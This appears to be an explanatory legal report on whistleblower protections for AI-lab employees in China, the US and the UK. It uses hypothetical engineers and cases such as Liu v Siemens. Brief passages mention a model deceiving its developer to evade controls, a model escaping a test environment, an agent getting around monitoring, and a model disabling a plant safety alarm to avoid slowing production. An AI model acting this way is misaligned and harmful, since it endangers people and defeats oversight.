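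Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned fellow doctors in a private chat group on 30 December 2019 about patients with a disease resembling SARS. The police reprimanded him for spreading false statements. He died of COVID-19 in February 2020, and a month later investigators from Beijing found the reprimand improper and the police withdrew it. Li hadn't reported to an authority, but like Lin he warned of a new danger on which officials had no settled position.

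The Future of Life Institute recounts a case unrelated to AI at Alibaba, which now develops leading AI models. In August 2021, a woman who worked there went public with an allegation that her manager and a client had sexually assaulted her, after the company ignored her internal complaint. Alibaba fired the manager, but in November it fired her too, for "spreading false information" and damaging its reputation. It also dismissed ten colleagues who had publicised the case inside the company.

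### What the labs offer

The institute's index has three indicators on whistleblowing, which assess how much of its policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. To judge quality, the institute rates 29 items from 0 to 10, drawing mainly on the EU Whistleblower Directive and two international standards. The items include anonymous two-way reporting, a ban on retaliation, and protection for people who report breaches of a company's own AI safety commitments.

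The average scores for policy quality in the latest two editions were:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | not included | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Alibaba's half point comes from a code of ethics it filed with American securities regulators in 2014. The code tells employees to report violations of law or company policy to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation. It scored 7 for the range of wrongdoing it covers, but nothing for anonymous reporting or any AI-specific item.

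Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't respond to the Future of Life Institute's latest survey of AI companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Z.ai responded but skipped the questions on whistleblowing. In the survey a year earlier, the company, then called Zhipu, chose "Prefer not to answer" for the same section.

The scores need some care, because the institute gives a zero whenever it has no information. DeepSeek might have a policy that only its staff can read, and it would still get a zero. AIWI, which helped with the research on policy quality, also campaigns for stronger protection. Still, it is hard to hold a company to a policy that nobody outside can read, and a company with a good policy would have little reason to skip the institute's questions.

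The Future of Life Institute found no public record of retaliation at DeepSeek or Z.ai. That is not very reassuring, because China censors its press and employees may have been too afraid to complain. The institute recommends that all three Chinese companies establish and publish a whistleblower policy.

Some large Chinese technology companies run active reporting channels, but these are for corruption. Tencent, for instance, publishes yearly figures on staff it has dismissed for offences such as bribery. An investigator who mostly handles supplier kickbacks may not know what to do with test results about control systems.

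### The anonymous post about Huawei's Pangu model

The best-known public complaint by an apparent insider at a Chinese AI lab was about copying. On 4 July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis of Pangu Pro MoE, a model from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab. The analysis compared statistical patterns in the model's parameters with those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B and found a correlation of 0.927. HonestAGI concluded that Huawei had derived its model from Alibaba's instead of training it from scratch.

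The lab denied this the next day. It said it had developed and trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and had not built it by further training another company's model. It acknowledged that some of the code drew on open-source work, but said it had followed the licences. Members of the Pangu team also objected that HonestAGI's method finds strong resemblances between unrelated models.

On 6 July an anonymous writer who claimed to work on the Pangu team published a long post on GitHub, an American site for sharing code. According to the post, one group in the lab had modified Qwen models and presented them as Pangu, while colleagues who were training models from scratch struggled with unreliable chips and lost credit for their work. The writer also described colleagues leaving for competitors.

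Huawei doesn't seem to have answered the post in detail, and no regulator or court seems to have published a finding on it. Nobody has publicly confirmed the writer's identity. The claims therefore remain unproven, and HonestAGI's statistics are disputed evidence for them.

The writer named managers and described internal reorganisations to prove that the post was genuine. Those details made it more credible, but they would also have helped Huawei identify the writer. Lin would face the same problem if she published her test results, since perhaps five people have seen them. The post also appeared only after Huawei had released the model, which would be too late for her.

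### Which Chinese laws a report abroad could break

Suppose Lin writes to the AI Office and attaches her test logs. At least four sets of rules come into play:

| Rules | What they forbid | Do they apply to Lin? |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Giving data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval | Almost certainly, if she attaches files |
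| Criminal Law, Article 219-1 | Illegally providing trade secrets to an overseas organisation or person | Probably, if the logs count as a trade secret |
| State Secrets Law and Criminal Law, Article 111 | Illegally providing state secrets or intelligence to an overseas organisation or person | Plainly, if the lab does classified work; otherwise uncertain |
| Counter-Espionage Law | Colluding with a foreign organisation to provide documents or data "related to national security and interests" | Uncertain |

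The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, electronic or not, so a screenshot counts. The AI Office investigates and fines companies, so a Chinese authority would probably treat it as a law-enforcement body even though it isn't a police force. Lin might argue that a description from memory isn't "stored" data, but relying on that argument would be risky. The penalties mostly apply to organisations, but people directly responsible for a breach can be fined up to 500,000 yuan if the consequences are serious.

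The trade-secret offence carries heavier penalties, up to five years in prison and more in serious cases. It covers passing secrets to any overseas recipient, including journalists and charities, and prosecutors don't have to show that the company lost money. The lab would surely argue that unpublished test results are a trade secret. The new administrative rules strengthen that argument because they extend protection to data and algorithms (Mok, *Provisions for the Protection of Trade Secrets*, 2026). They also allow fines of up to 5 million yuan (National Law Review, *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations*, 2026).

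State secrets are harder to assess. Only authorised bodies can classify information, and a private lab without government contracts would normally hold nothing classified. But the Supreme People's Court said in 2001 that a document without a secrecy marking can still lead to a conviction if the person knew or should have known that it concerned national security and interests. Article 111 also covers "intelligence", meaning unpublished information about those interests, and sentences can reach life imprisonment. A court could decide that tests of a model's ability to attack power stations are covered, and Lin could not reliably find out beforehand.

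Since the revised law took effect in July 2023, its definition of espionage has covered documents and data beyond state secrets and intelligence. When a Chinese person provides these to a foreign organisation that isn't a spy agency, the definition requires collusion. A single anonymous message would be hard to describe as collusion, but months of answering an official's follow-up questions would look more like it. The two-way inbox that makes the AI Office's tool useful for technical reports could therefore also increase Lin's legal risk.

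No prosecution of a Chinese AI researcher for reporting a safety problem to a foreign regulator seems to have become public, so predicting how the courts would treat one means reading the statutes. But the rules on data and trade secrets fit the facts closely enough that Lin would probably break at least one of them.

### Limits on travel

Lin may also be unable to report from abroad. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travelers might reveal confidential information about China's progress or be detained there by the Americans. The technology publication *The Information* reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had been told they could not travel freely, and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding their passports.

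Some of these travel restrictions have a clear legal basis. People who work with state secrets need approval to leave the country, and the Counter-Espionage Law lets the state security ministry bar a citizen from leaving if she might endanger national security abroad. The reported instructions to AI researchers seem to cover people outside those groups, and their legal basis is unclear. They may not apply to an ordinary engineer like Lin, but she can't assume she could leave after sending a report.

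### Anonymous channels abroad

People can send reports from anywhere through the AI Office's whistleblower tool without giving a name. That would protect Lin only if nobody could trace her message by other means. Chinese internet and mobile accounts are tied to real identities, and a lab can monitor its own laptops and network. She could hide her connection with a VPN, but she could be fined for using one without official authorisation. The tool also accepts reports only in official EU languages, so she couldn't write in Chinese.

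The contents of her report could identify her even if the connection didn't. In a small lab, only a few people would know about a particular test, so a question about it from the AI Office could expose her, as in Maya's case.

Timing is an even bigger problem. The AI Office has promised to tell people within fourteen days whether it is the right authority, but Lin's lab plans to publish the weights in fourteen days. Until then the model isn't on the European market, so the Office might have no power over it. Lin would be risking prison for a report that might change nothing even if it arrived before publication.

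She could write to a foreign non-profit or a journalist instead. The Data Security Law's ban on giving data to foreign law-enforcement bodies wouldn't apply, but the criminal offences still would. A general warning without files or figures would expose her to less risk, although nobody abroad could check it.

Foreign channels offer an insider on the mainland some anonymity, but no protection if that anonymity fails. They make more sense when Chinese authorities have ignored a report or are part of the problem, and when the information will still be useful after the release.

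### Staff in Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States

Chinese AI companies also employ people outside the mainland, whose legal risk depends partly on their citizenship. China's Criminal Law applies to Chinese citizens abroad, so a Chinese engineer in Singapore who sent her employer's trade secrets to the AI Office could face prosecution when she returned to China. A Canadian colleague would have less to fear, though she too could be arrested on a business trip to China if the authorities regarded the report as a threat to national security.

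Article 36 covers data stored in China, so an engineer whose test results are on a server in Hangzhou has a harder case than one whose results are on a server in Singapore.

Hong Kong has its own legal system and no general whistleblower law. Its Safeguarding National Security Ordinance of 2024 criminalises the unlawful disclosure of state secrets, which can include technological secrets. The ordinance provides a narrow defence for people who reveal a serious threat to public safety, if the public interest in disclosure clearly outweighs the harm. The mainland's State Secrets Law has no such defence.

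Hong Kong's stock exchange may do more for insiders than the city's legislature. Under the exchange's Corporate Governance Code, a listed company should have a whistleblowing policy and system that let employees, customers and suppliers raise concerns "in confidence and anonymity" with the audit committee or another committee made up mostly of independent directors. They can raise possible improprieties in any matter related to the company, which is broad enough to include a manager hiding dangerous test results. A company may depart from this provision if it explains why in its annual report.

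The code applies to the company wherever its staff work, so an engineer in Beijing could use the channel too. Alibaba and Tencent have their main listings in Hong Kong, and Z.ai and another developer, MiniMax, listed there in January 2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are private companies. The code doesn't require a company to publish its policy, so Z.ai could comply and still score zero on the index.

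Independent directors may know little about AI, and the exchange can criticise a company for breaking its rules but can't give a dismissed engineer her job back. The channel would still let an employee of a listed lab warn people above her manager without sending anything abroad, which avoids most of the secrecy laws.

Singapore has no general whistleblower law either. An employee there can claim wrongful dismissal, and if the company sued her for breach of confidence, she might argue in her defence that disclosure was in the public interest. That defence would not bind a court in China.

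Staff in the United States have the clearest rights. An engineer at a Chinese company's office in San Jose can use California's general whistleblower statute if she reports a violation of law. SB 53 would also cover some reports of danger if her employer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and her job involves assessing or managing the most serious risks. She could also write to American authorities without breaking American secrecy law if she followed the rules on confidential documents. If she is a Chinese citizen, the trade-secret offence in China's Criminal Law would still apply to her.

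## An employee abroad who reports to an American authority

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, accepts tips from anywhere in the world and pays for the best ones. But the law that lets it pay foreigners doesn't protect them from being fired for reporting, as a compliance officer at Siemens in China learned.

### Liu Meng-Lin and Siemens

Liu Meng-Lin, a citizen of Taiwan, worked for a Chinese subsidiary of Siemens, where he was responsible for making sure that the healthcare business obeyed the law. Siemens is a German engineering group whose shares then traded in New York. National Law Review's *Second Circuit Affirms No Extraterritorial Application For Dodd-Frank Anti-Retaliation Provision* recounts his claim that he had discovered improper payments to officials in connection with sales of medical equipment in China and North Korea. American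 law forbids companies with US-listed shares to bribe foreign officials, so Siemens may have broken it even if it did nothing in America.

Liu told his superiors about the payments. He said that Siemens then reduced his authority and dismissed him. After losing his job, he reported the payments to the SEC and sued Siemens in New York under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial markets that bans retaliation against whistleblowers.

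The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled against Liu in August 2014. It started from the presumption that federal statutes do not apply abroad, and found no sign that Congress wanted the ban on retaliation to be an exception. It then considered whether his case was foreign. Apart from the stock listing, everything in it was, including the worker, the employer, the payments and the internal reports. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Liu v. Siemens AG* (2014), the ban does not protect a foreigner who works abroad for a foreign company "where all events related to the disclosures occurred abroad".

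Liu's best argument was that the SEC's rules let foreigners collect rewards under the same Act, so Congress must have had people like him in mind. The judges answered that paying a foreign informant intrudes much less on another country than telling a foreign company how to treat its foreign staff. This seems right as far as sovereignty goes, but it means an informant abroad can collect an American reward and still have no American remedy if she loses her job for reporting.

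The ruling leaves some room for cases with stronger American links. A worker in Shanghai whose boss in New York ordered the dismissal could try to argue that her case differs from Liu's, though Garvey, who had warned his superiors in New York, lost under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Liu would also face another obstacle today, because the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only people who have already reported to the SEC. Liu had reported only inside the company when he lost his job.

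### What the SEC pays

Five weeks after the Siemens ruling, the SEC announced an award of more than $30 million, its largest at the time, to someone living abroad. The SEC reasoned in its order that the ruling did not prevent the award because any tip that leads to a successful American enforcement case has a sufficient link to the United States.

An informant who volunteers original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million gets between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) notes that the agency may be more interested in a tip when parts of the violation happened abroad, because its staff have more trouble finding evidence there. This greater interest can raise the percentage.

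SEC awards fell sharply in 2025, to just over $60 million for 48 people in the year to September from more than $255 million for 47 people a year earlier, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Totals vary a lot because a few cases account for most of the money. Two people shared $98 million from one case in 2024, but the total fell by more than half even without it. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* reports that experts warn foreigners, like Americans, will be less likely to come forward without an award. Foreigners may have more reason to stay silent, since they often have no American protection against dismissal and the award is their only compensation.

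The SEC doesn't say how many of the 48 live abroad, but it reports that the most tips from outside the United States in 2025 came from Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy, Germany and China. Italy and China replaced India and Australia from the 2024 list, according to the employment law firm Outten & Golden. Two individuals sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips in 2025, and the SEC doesn't say where they live. One person who sends many tips could change the ranking, so China's place on the list doesn't show that insiders there have become more willing to report.

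Some of the program's rules matter especially to people abroad:

- An anonymous informant needs a lawyer to be eligible for an award.
- Compliance officers like Liu usually have to report inside the company and wait 120 days before their tip can earn one.
- Employees of foreign governments can't get awards, which could exclude staff at some state-owned companies.
- The SEC rejects information that the informant obtained by committing a crime under American law. Breaking another country's secrecy law isn't on the list of disqualifications, although the informant can still go to prison for it at home.

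The award also depends on how much the SEC collects. In one 2025 case, the informant helped the investigation considerably but received nothing because the SEC hadn't collected any money when it issued the order. That could easily happen with a foreign company that keeps its assets in its own country.

### Misleading investors

The SEC's program takes reports of possible violations of American securities law, which mainly concerns what companies tell investors.

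Priya, a hypothetical engineer in Singapore, tests models for a Chinese company whose shares trade in New York, as Alibaba's and Baidu's do. She finds that the company's newest model gives usable help with growing a dangerous virus. If the company has told investors nothing about this risk, the SEC probably can't do much, because securities law doesn't require a company to make safe models.

Suppose instead that the annual report tells investors outside experts tested the model and found no such risk. The SEC could then have a case if the false statement was "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Priya's test results prove that the statement is false, but not that investors would care. An internal forecast showing that a fifth of the company's cloud revenue depends on the model's reputation would help prove that they would.

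A warning can also mislead investors. In 2019 Facebook paid the SEC $100 million after warning that its users' data might be misused when it knew that the data already had been. A developer would run a similar risk if, a month after its model escaped a test environment, it warned investors that the model "could" do so.

The SEC has penalised Chinese companies. Luckin Coffee, a chain that Nasdaq had delisted a few months earlier, agreed in December 2020 to pay a $180 million penalty for inventing sales. Companies that want American investors have a reason to settle, and the SEC can suspend trading in a company's shares or cancel their registration. But it can't order Alibaba to withdraw a model. Alibaba could correct its annual report, comply fully, and still offer the model.

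An employee of a private developer such as DeepSeek has even less to report to the SEC. American rules against securities fraud also cover private companies, but only if they sell shares to investors in the United States. If a developer has no American investors, the SEC has no one to protect, even when the developer's model is dangerous.

If Priya's company dismissed her, American courts would probably treat her as they treated Liu and Garvey, so she would depend on Singapore's limited remedies. A colleague in Beijing would also have to worry about China's secrecy laws.

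### Who can report under California's SB 53

California's SB 53 fits Priya's information better, because it protects some warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken. Section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, bars large AI developers, and smaller ones that train equally big models, from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also protects reports that the developer broke SB 53's transparency rules.

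A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definitions, also on FindLaw, list four kinds of incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model and someone dies or gets hurt.
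4. A model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

It is unclear how many people this covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, because the first kind of incident concerns theft of the weights. A narrow reading could include only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Neither reading covers contractors, even though companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

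Employees who aren't "covered" can still report breaches of law under California's general whistleblower statute, including breaches of the new rules in SB 53. For instance, SB 53 prohibits large developers from misleading the public about their models' catastrophic risks, so a software engineer who has seen test results that contradict a published safety report can take those results to the state's Attorney General.

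A report of danger must meet more than the threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion. A cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The power-station attacks that Lin found would probably not qualify if a person had to direct the model, no matter how many people lost electricity. The text does cover expert-level help with biological weapons, whoever asks for it, so Priya's virus would fit better.

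### Whether a report to a foreign authority counts

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with power to investigate the problem. It doesn't cover reports to foreign authorities, so if Maya had told only the AI Office about her company's lax security, SB 53 wouldn't protect her.

The general statute is a little more promising because it protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency" without specifying whose, so Maya could argue that the AI Office is one. But the report must concern a breach of federal, state or local law, so a breach of the EU AI Act is not enough. She would have to show that the same facts also broke an American law. For example, if her employer had published a safety framework that promised to restrict access to the weights, failing to follow it would break SB 53.

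It would be safer for Maya to send the Attorney General the same report before she writes to Brussels. If her employer then fired her, it would probably say it fired her for giving confidential files to a foreign regulator. Once she had shown that her report to the Attorney General contributed to the dismissal, the company would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons". It seems unsettled whether a report to a foreign regulator is a legitimate reason to fire someone.

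### Staff outside California

The Institute for Law & AI reads SB 53 as covering only employees whose contracts are governed by California law. The statutory section doesn't specify which law must govern the contract or where the employee must work. It requires developers to send regular notices to covered employees who work remotely, but doesn't specify whether these include a tester in another country.

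California's courts, much like federal courts, presume that a statute doesn't apply outside the legislature's territory. A tester who works in London under an English contract would therefore almost certainly lose a claim under a California statute. Someone who lives in Lisbon, has a California contract and reports every day to a team in San Francisco would have a better argument, though a judge could still reject it.

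SB 53 can apply to foreign developers. It covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only two publicly known developers over the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI. Neither is Chinese, so the law may not apply at all to the foreign developers whose staff have the fewest alternatives.

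### The criticism that the bill shrank

In March 2025, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was mostly about whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, as its title shows. The Legislature later added the transparency rules and narrowed the whistleblower section.

Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that campaigns for government transparency, supported an early draft of California's AI safety law partly because its whistleblower protection was broad. She told the San Francisco Public Press, in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, that lawmakers had "winnowed" the protection down to certain people in certain parts of a company, and to catastrophic threats only. Her criticism is fair for reports of danger, but it leaves out the breaches that every employee can now report.

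Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts that the law's many qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive, and criticizes it for not providing for compensatory or punitive damages. The new section mentions only injunctions and lawyers' fees, but the Institute for Law & AI thinks a successful employee would get damages anyway. The institute is more worried that the state's own penalty for retaliation is capped at $10,000 per violation.

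An employee with a well-founded warning could be safe from retaliation and still see nothing done about the danger. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a developer has broken no law, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change anything.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Workers there rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which is in some ways better than California's new one because it covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger even if only one person could be seriously hurt. Among public bodies, it protects reports only to federal, state and local ones, so it doesn't help someone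 who reports to an EU authority in Brussels.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, uses California's definition of a covered employee. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the Act forbids retaliation against those who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. They can use the state Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline, and the Act exempts their reports from public-records requests. A tester in Singapore would have the same difficulty as under SB 53, because the Act regulates employment in one American state.

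Illinois demands more of foreign companies. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must list the company's names, its addresses and, if it is privately held, anyone who owns 5% or more. "Deploying" includes making a model available for others to copy, so publishing the weights could count. A privately held Chinese developer that crossed both thresholds would have to tell Illinois who owns it.

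The Act also requires the state's emergency management agency to set up a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. The text doesn't require those people to live in Illinois. Officials must review reports from developers, but they only "may" review those from the public.

### The bills in Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would be the first federal law to protect whistleblowers at AI companies specifically. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced it in May 2025, and it went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass in some form. Sayidali and colleagues write that this version also covers contractors and improves the remedies. Congress doesn't seem to have passed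 it by early December.

The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, and it would set no minimum number of victims. It would also stop companies from forcing disputes over this protection into private arbitration. People could report to regulators, law enforcement or members of Congress, and a court would probably take those to mean American ones.

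The Siemens ruling is the main difficulty for staff abroad, because judges would again look for a clear sign that Congress meant to protect people outside the United States. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the matching House bill, mentions foreign entities, but as possible thieves of AI technology, which wouldn't persuade a court that the bill covers an engineer in Singapore. One sentence extending it to employees abroad, at least those of American companies, would settle the matter.

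The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a broader discussion draft, has its own section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

### Which American body could act on a foreign model

Suppose Priya's company has published its model's weights and thousands of American businesses use the model. According to the Institute for Law & AI, no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, so an agency would have to use a power that Congress created for another purpose.

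The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including foreign ones that cause foreseeable injury in the United States. In 2025 it brought a case against Apitor, a Chinese maker of toy robots, over the collection of children's location data. The settlement included a $500,000 penalty, which the FTC suspended because Apitor couldn't pay. If Priya's company told American customers that its model was safe, her results could support a similar case. If it made no such claim, the FTC would have to argue that publishing the model was unfair to consumers, which is harder when the likely victims of a virus aren't its customers.

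The Department of Commerce has a stronger power. Since 2019 it has been able to ban transactions in information technology from countries the government regards as adversaries, including China, if they pose an undue risk to national security. In 2024 it used this power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, and it didn't need Kaspersky's cooperation to do so. The department wouldn't need to show that Priya's company had broken any law, which suits her report because the report is about a danger.

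However, the power rests on an emergency-powers statute that doesn't let the government restrict trade in "informational materials". In 2020 a federal judge blocked the department's attempt to ban TikTok, largely for that reason. A developer could argue that published weights are informational materials too. Even if the government won, copies would remain on American computers, as in Europe, but companies with American customers and bank accounts would be far more likely to stop using them.

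The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could check Priya's claim first. The center evaluates models and has already published tests of DeepSeek's models. It can't order a developer to do anything, but it can download an open-weight model without the developer's permission, so a report listing the questions to put to the model could be enough for the center to check the claim. If the center got the same results as Priya, the government could rely on its own tests and leave her documents out of the case, which would make her harder to identify.

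The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would make a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for handling insiders' reports. It covers developers that operate in "interstate or foreign commerce" and counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. In September, LegiScan listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

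Until Congress passes something like it, Priya should probably write to the Commerce Department, and to the SEC if her company has misled its investors. The Commerce Department seems to have no inbox designed for insiders at AI companies, and it wouldn't pay her for the warning.

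## An engineer in London

Priya could write to American authorities with some power over her employer, but no American law would protect her job. British law protects an engineer in London even when the danger she reports is abroad, but British authorities can do little about that danger.

Nadia, a hypothetical engineer, works in London for the British subsidiary of an American AI company. The company trained its newest model in the United States and sells it to chemical manufacturers in Germany, which use it to help run their plants. In simulations, the model switched off a safety alarm in 6 of 400 runs because the alarm was slowing production. Nadia's team put the chance of a serious accident at a customer's plant within a year at about one in ten. Her managers in California saw the results and kept selling the model.

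### Who the law covers

British whistleblower law is mostly in Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which Parliament added through the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the 1998 Act followed a series of scandals and disasters in which staff had often known about serious problems but were afraid to speak up. Part IVA applies in England, Scotland and Wales, and Northern Ireland has its own version.

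The law protects a worker who makes a "protected disclosure". To qualify, she must report the right kind of information and meet the conditions for the recipient she chooses. She can lose that protection by choosing the wrong recipient, even if everything she reported was true.

"Worker" here includes employees, agency staff and consultants who do the work personally, so it covers many of the outside testers whom California's SB 53 leaves out. It is narrower than the EU's directive in some ways. For example, the Court of Appeal held in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025) that a job applicant outside the health service couldn't claim.

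Nadia qualifies easily. She would also qualify if the American parent employed her directly under a Californian contract, because the 1996 Act applies whichever country's law governs the contract.

### What she can report

The government's guidance for bodies that receive reports, *Whistleblowing*, lists the kinds of wrongdoing that count:

- a criminal offence
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
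- danger to someone's health or safety
- damage to the environment
- sexual harassment, which the *Employment Rights Act 2025* added
- deliberate concealment of any of these.

The fourth item, danger to health or safety, matters most for AI. Such a danger counts whether or not anyone has broken a law, and the Act sets no minimum number of victims. This addresses much of the complaint in the 2024 open letter from AI company employees, who wrote that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity.

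Under section 43B(2) of the Act, it makes no difference whether the failure happens in the United Kingdom or elsewhere, or which country's law applies to it. Danger to a worker in Ludwigshafen therefore counts as much as danger to one in Hull, and a breach of the EU's market rules or of German workplace law can count as a breach of a legal obligation. Ines, the invented tester in country D, might have lost her protection because the company had broken only C's law, but in Britain she would have kept it.

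### Whether a forecast of disaster is "likely" enough

The Act covers a report that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". Lewis Silkin explains that a future failure must be "more probable than not". The test comes from *Kraus v Penna* (2004), in which a consultant had warned that a client's redundancy plans could break employment law, and the appeal tribunal ruled that "could" was not enough.

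If that test applied to the disaster itself, it would exclude almost every warning about catastrophic AI risk. Nadia thinks there is a one in ten chance of an accident this year, so she believes it probably won't happen.

But the word "likely" in the Act modifies "endangered", and people can be in danger without being likely to get hurt. A driver who regularly goes through red lights endangers people on every trip, even though he will probably get home tonight without hitting anyone. On this reading, Nadia doesn't need a forecast, because the model is already running in chemical plants and she can say that the people who work there are being endangered now.

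If the company hadn't released the model yet, she would have to believe that the dangerous situation was more likely than not to arise. A launch date and a signed customer contract should be enough to support that belief, even if the chance of the launch killing someone was well under half.

The company's lawyers would fairly object that this reading has no lower limit, since almost any product has some chance of killing someone. A tribunal would probably want the risk to be more than trivial. It would also look for evidence, because a worker needs what Lewis Silkin calls "identifiable objective grounds" for her belief. Six failures in 400 simulated runs are such grounds, but a general feeling that AI is going badly is not.

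Nadia's lawyer could also cite *SCA Packaging v Boyle* (2009), a disability discrimination case in which the House of Lords read "likely" as "could well happen". A tribunal might read the word the same way in a safety report case, although *Kraus* is closer to her case because it concerned whistleblowing.

Forecasts about AI in general are much harder to fit into the Act. Suppose a colleague believes that the company's research has a 5% chance of producing, within ten years, a system that escapes human control. The events she fears depend on models nobody has built, so a tribunal could easily find that nobody is in danger or likely to be. No tribunal seems to have ruled on such a forecast. She would be safer reporting something that has already happened, such as an agent that got around the company's monitoring.

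Nadia could strengthen her own report in the same way. If the company told its German customers that the model never interferes with alarms, it may already have broken a legal obligation, and she wouldn't have to argue about probabilities.

### Belief, public interest and evidence

A worker can be protected even if she is wrong. The Act requires her to reasonably believe that the information tends to show wrongdoing, and Lewis Silkin notes that this can be enough even if the legal obligation she had in mind does not exist.

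She must also reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest, a condition Parliament added in 2013. The guidance suggests that tribunals look at how many people the wrongdoing affects, how serious it is, whether it was deliberate and who did it. A report about a large company that knowingly sells risky software to chemical plants should easily meet this condition.

The same 2013 reform removed good faith as a condition of protection, but a tribunal can still cut her compensation by up to 25% if she acted in bad faith.

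For evidence, Nadia should rely on results she can already see in the course of her job, because the Act protects the disclosure but not everything a worker does to prepare it. Lewis Silkin gives the example of an employee who hacked into a computer system to prove that it was insecure. The courts did not treat the hacking as part of his disclosure. The Act also does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, which could matter if her company does secret work for the government.

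### Whom she can tell

The conditions get stricter as the report moves further from the employer.

| Recipient | Conditions beyond those above | Example for Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Employer, or another person responsible for the problem | None for the employer; she must reasonably believe the other person is mainly responsible | Her manager in London, or the parent company |
| Legal adviser | She is seeking legal advice | A solicitor |
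| Prescribed person | She reasonably believes that the matter is within the body's remit and that the report is substantially true | Health and Safety Executive |
| Anyone else | She reasonably believes the report is substantially true, isn't acting for personal gain and is acting reasonably, and one of three further circumstances applies | AI Office in Brussels |
| Anyone, if the failure is exceptionally serious | As above, but without the three further circumstances | AI Office or a journalist |

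Nadia can tell her manager. It also seems sensible to write to the parent company, because it employs the people who can stop the sales.

The rule about other responsible people might also let her warn the German manufacturers. They are legally responsible for safety in their own plants, and a plant manager could disconnect the model the same afternoon. But her employer would call this leaking secrets to customers, and a tribunal might decide that the company that built the model was mainly responsible. She should get legal advice before warning them.

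Her safest first step is to talk to a legal adviser, since she doesn't have to show that her allegations are substantially true. A solicitor can also help her decide which of the later steps she is ready for.

A *prescribed person* is a body that ministers have put on an official list, along with a description of the matters workers can report to it. Nadia could go straight to one without telling her employer first.

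*Anyone else.* The three circumstances in the fourth row are that Nadia reasonably believes she will suffer for reporting to her employer or a prescribed person; that no prescribed person exists and she reasonably believes her employer would hide or destroy evidence; and that she has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing. She could use the last one once she had written to her managers.

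A tribunal would then ask whether it was reasonable to report to this recipient. It would consider how serious the danger is, whether it is continuing, and what the employer did after the first report. The AI Office should be a reasonable choice because it supervises the model's provider and has promised confidentiality, while a newspaper would be harder to justify.

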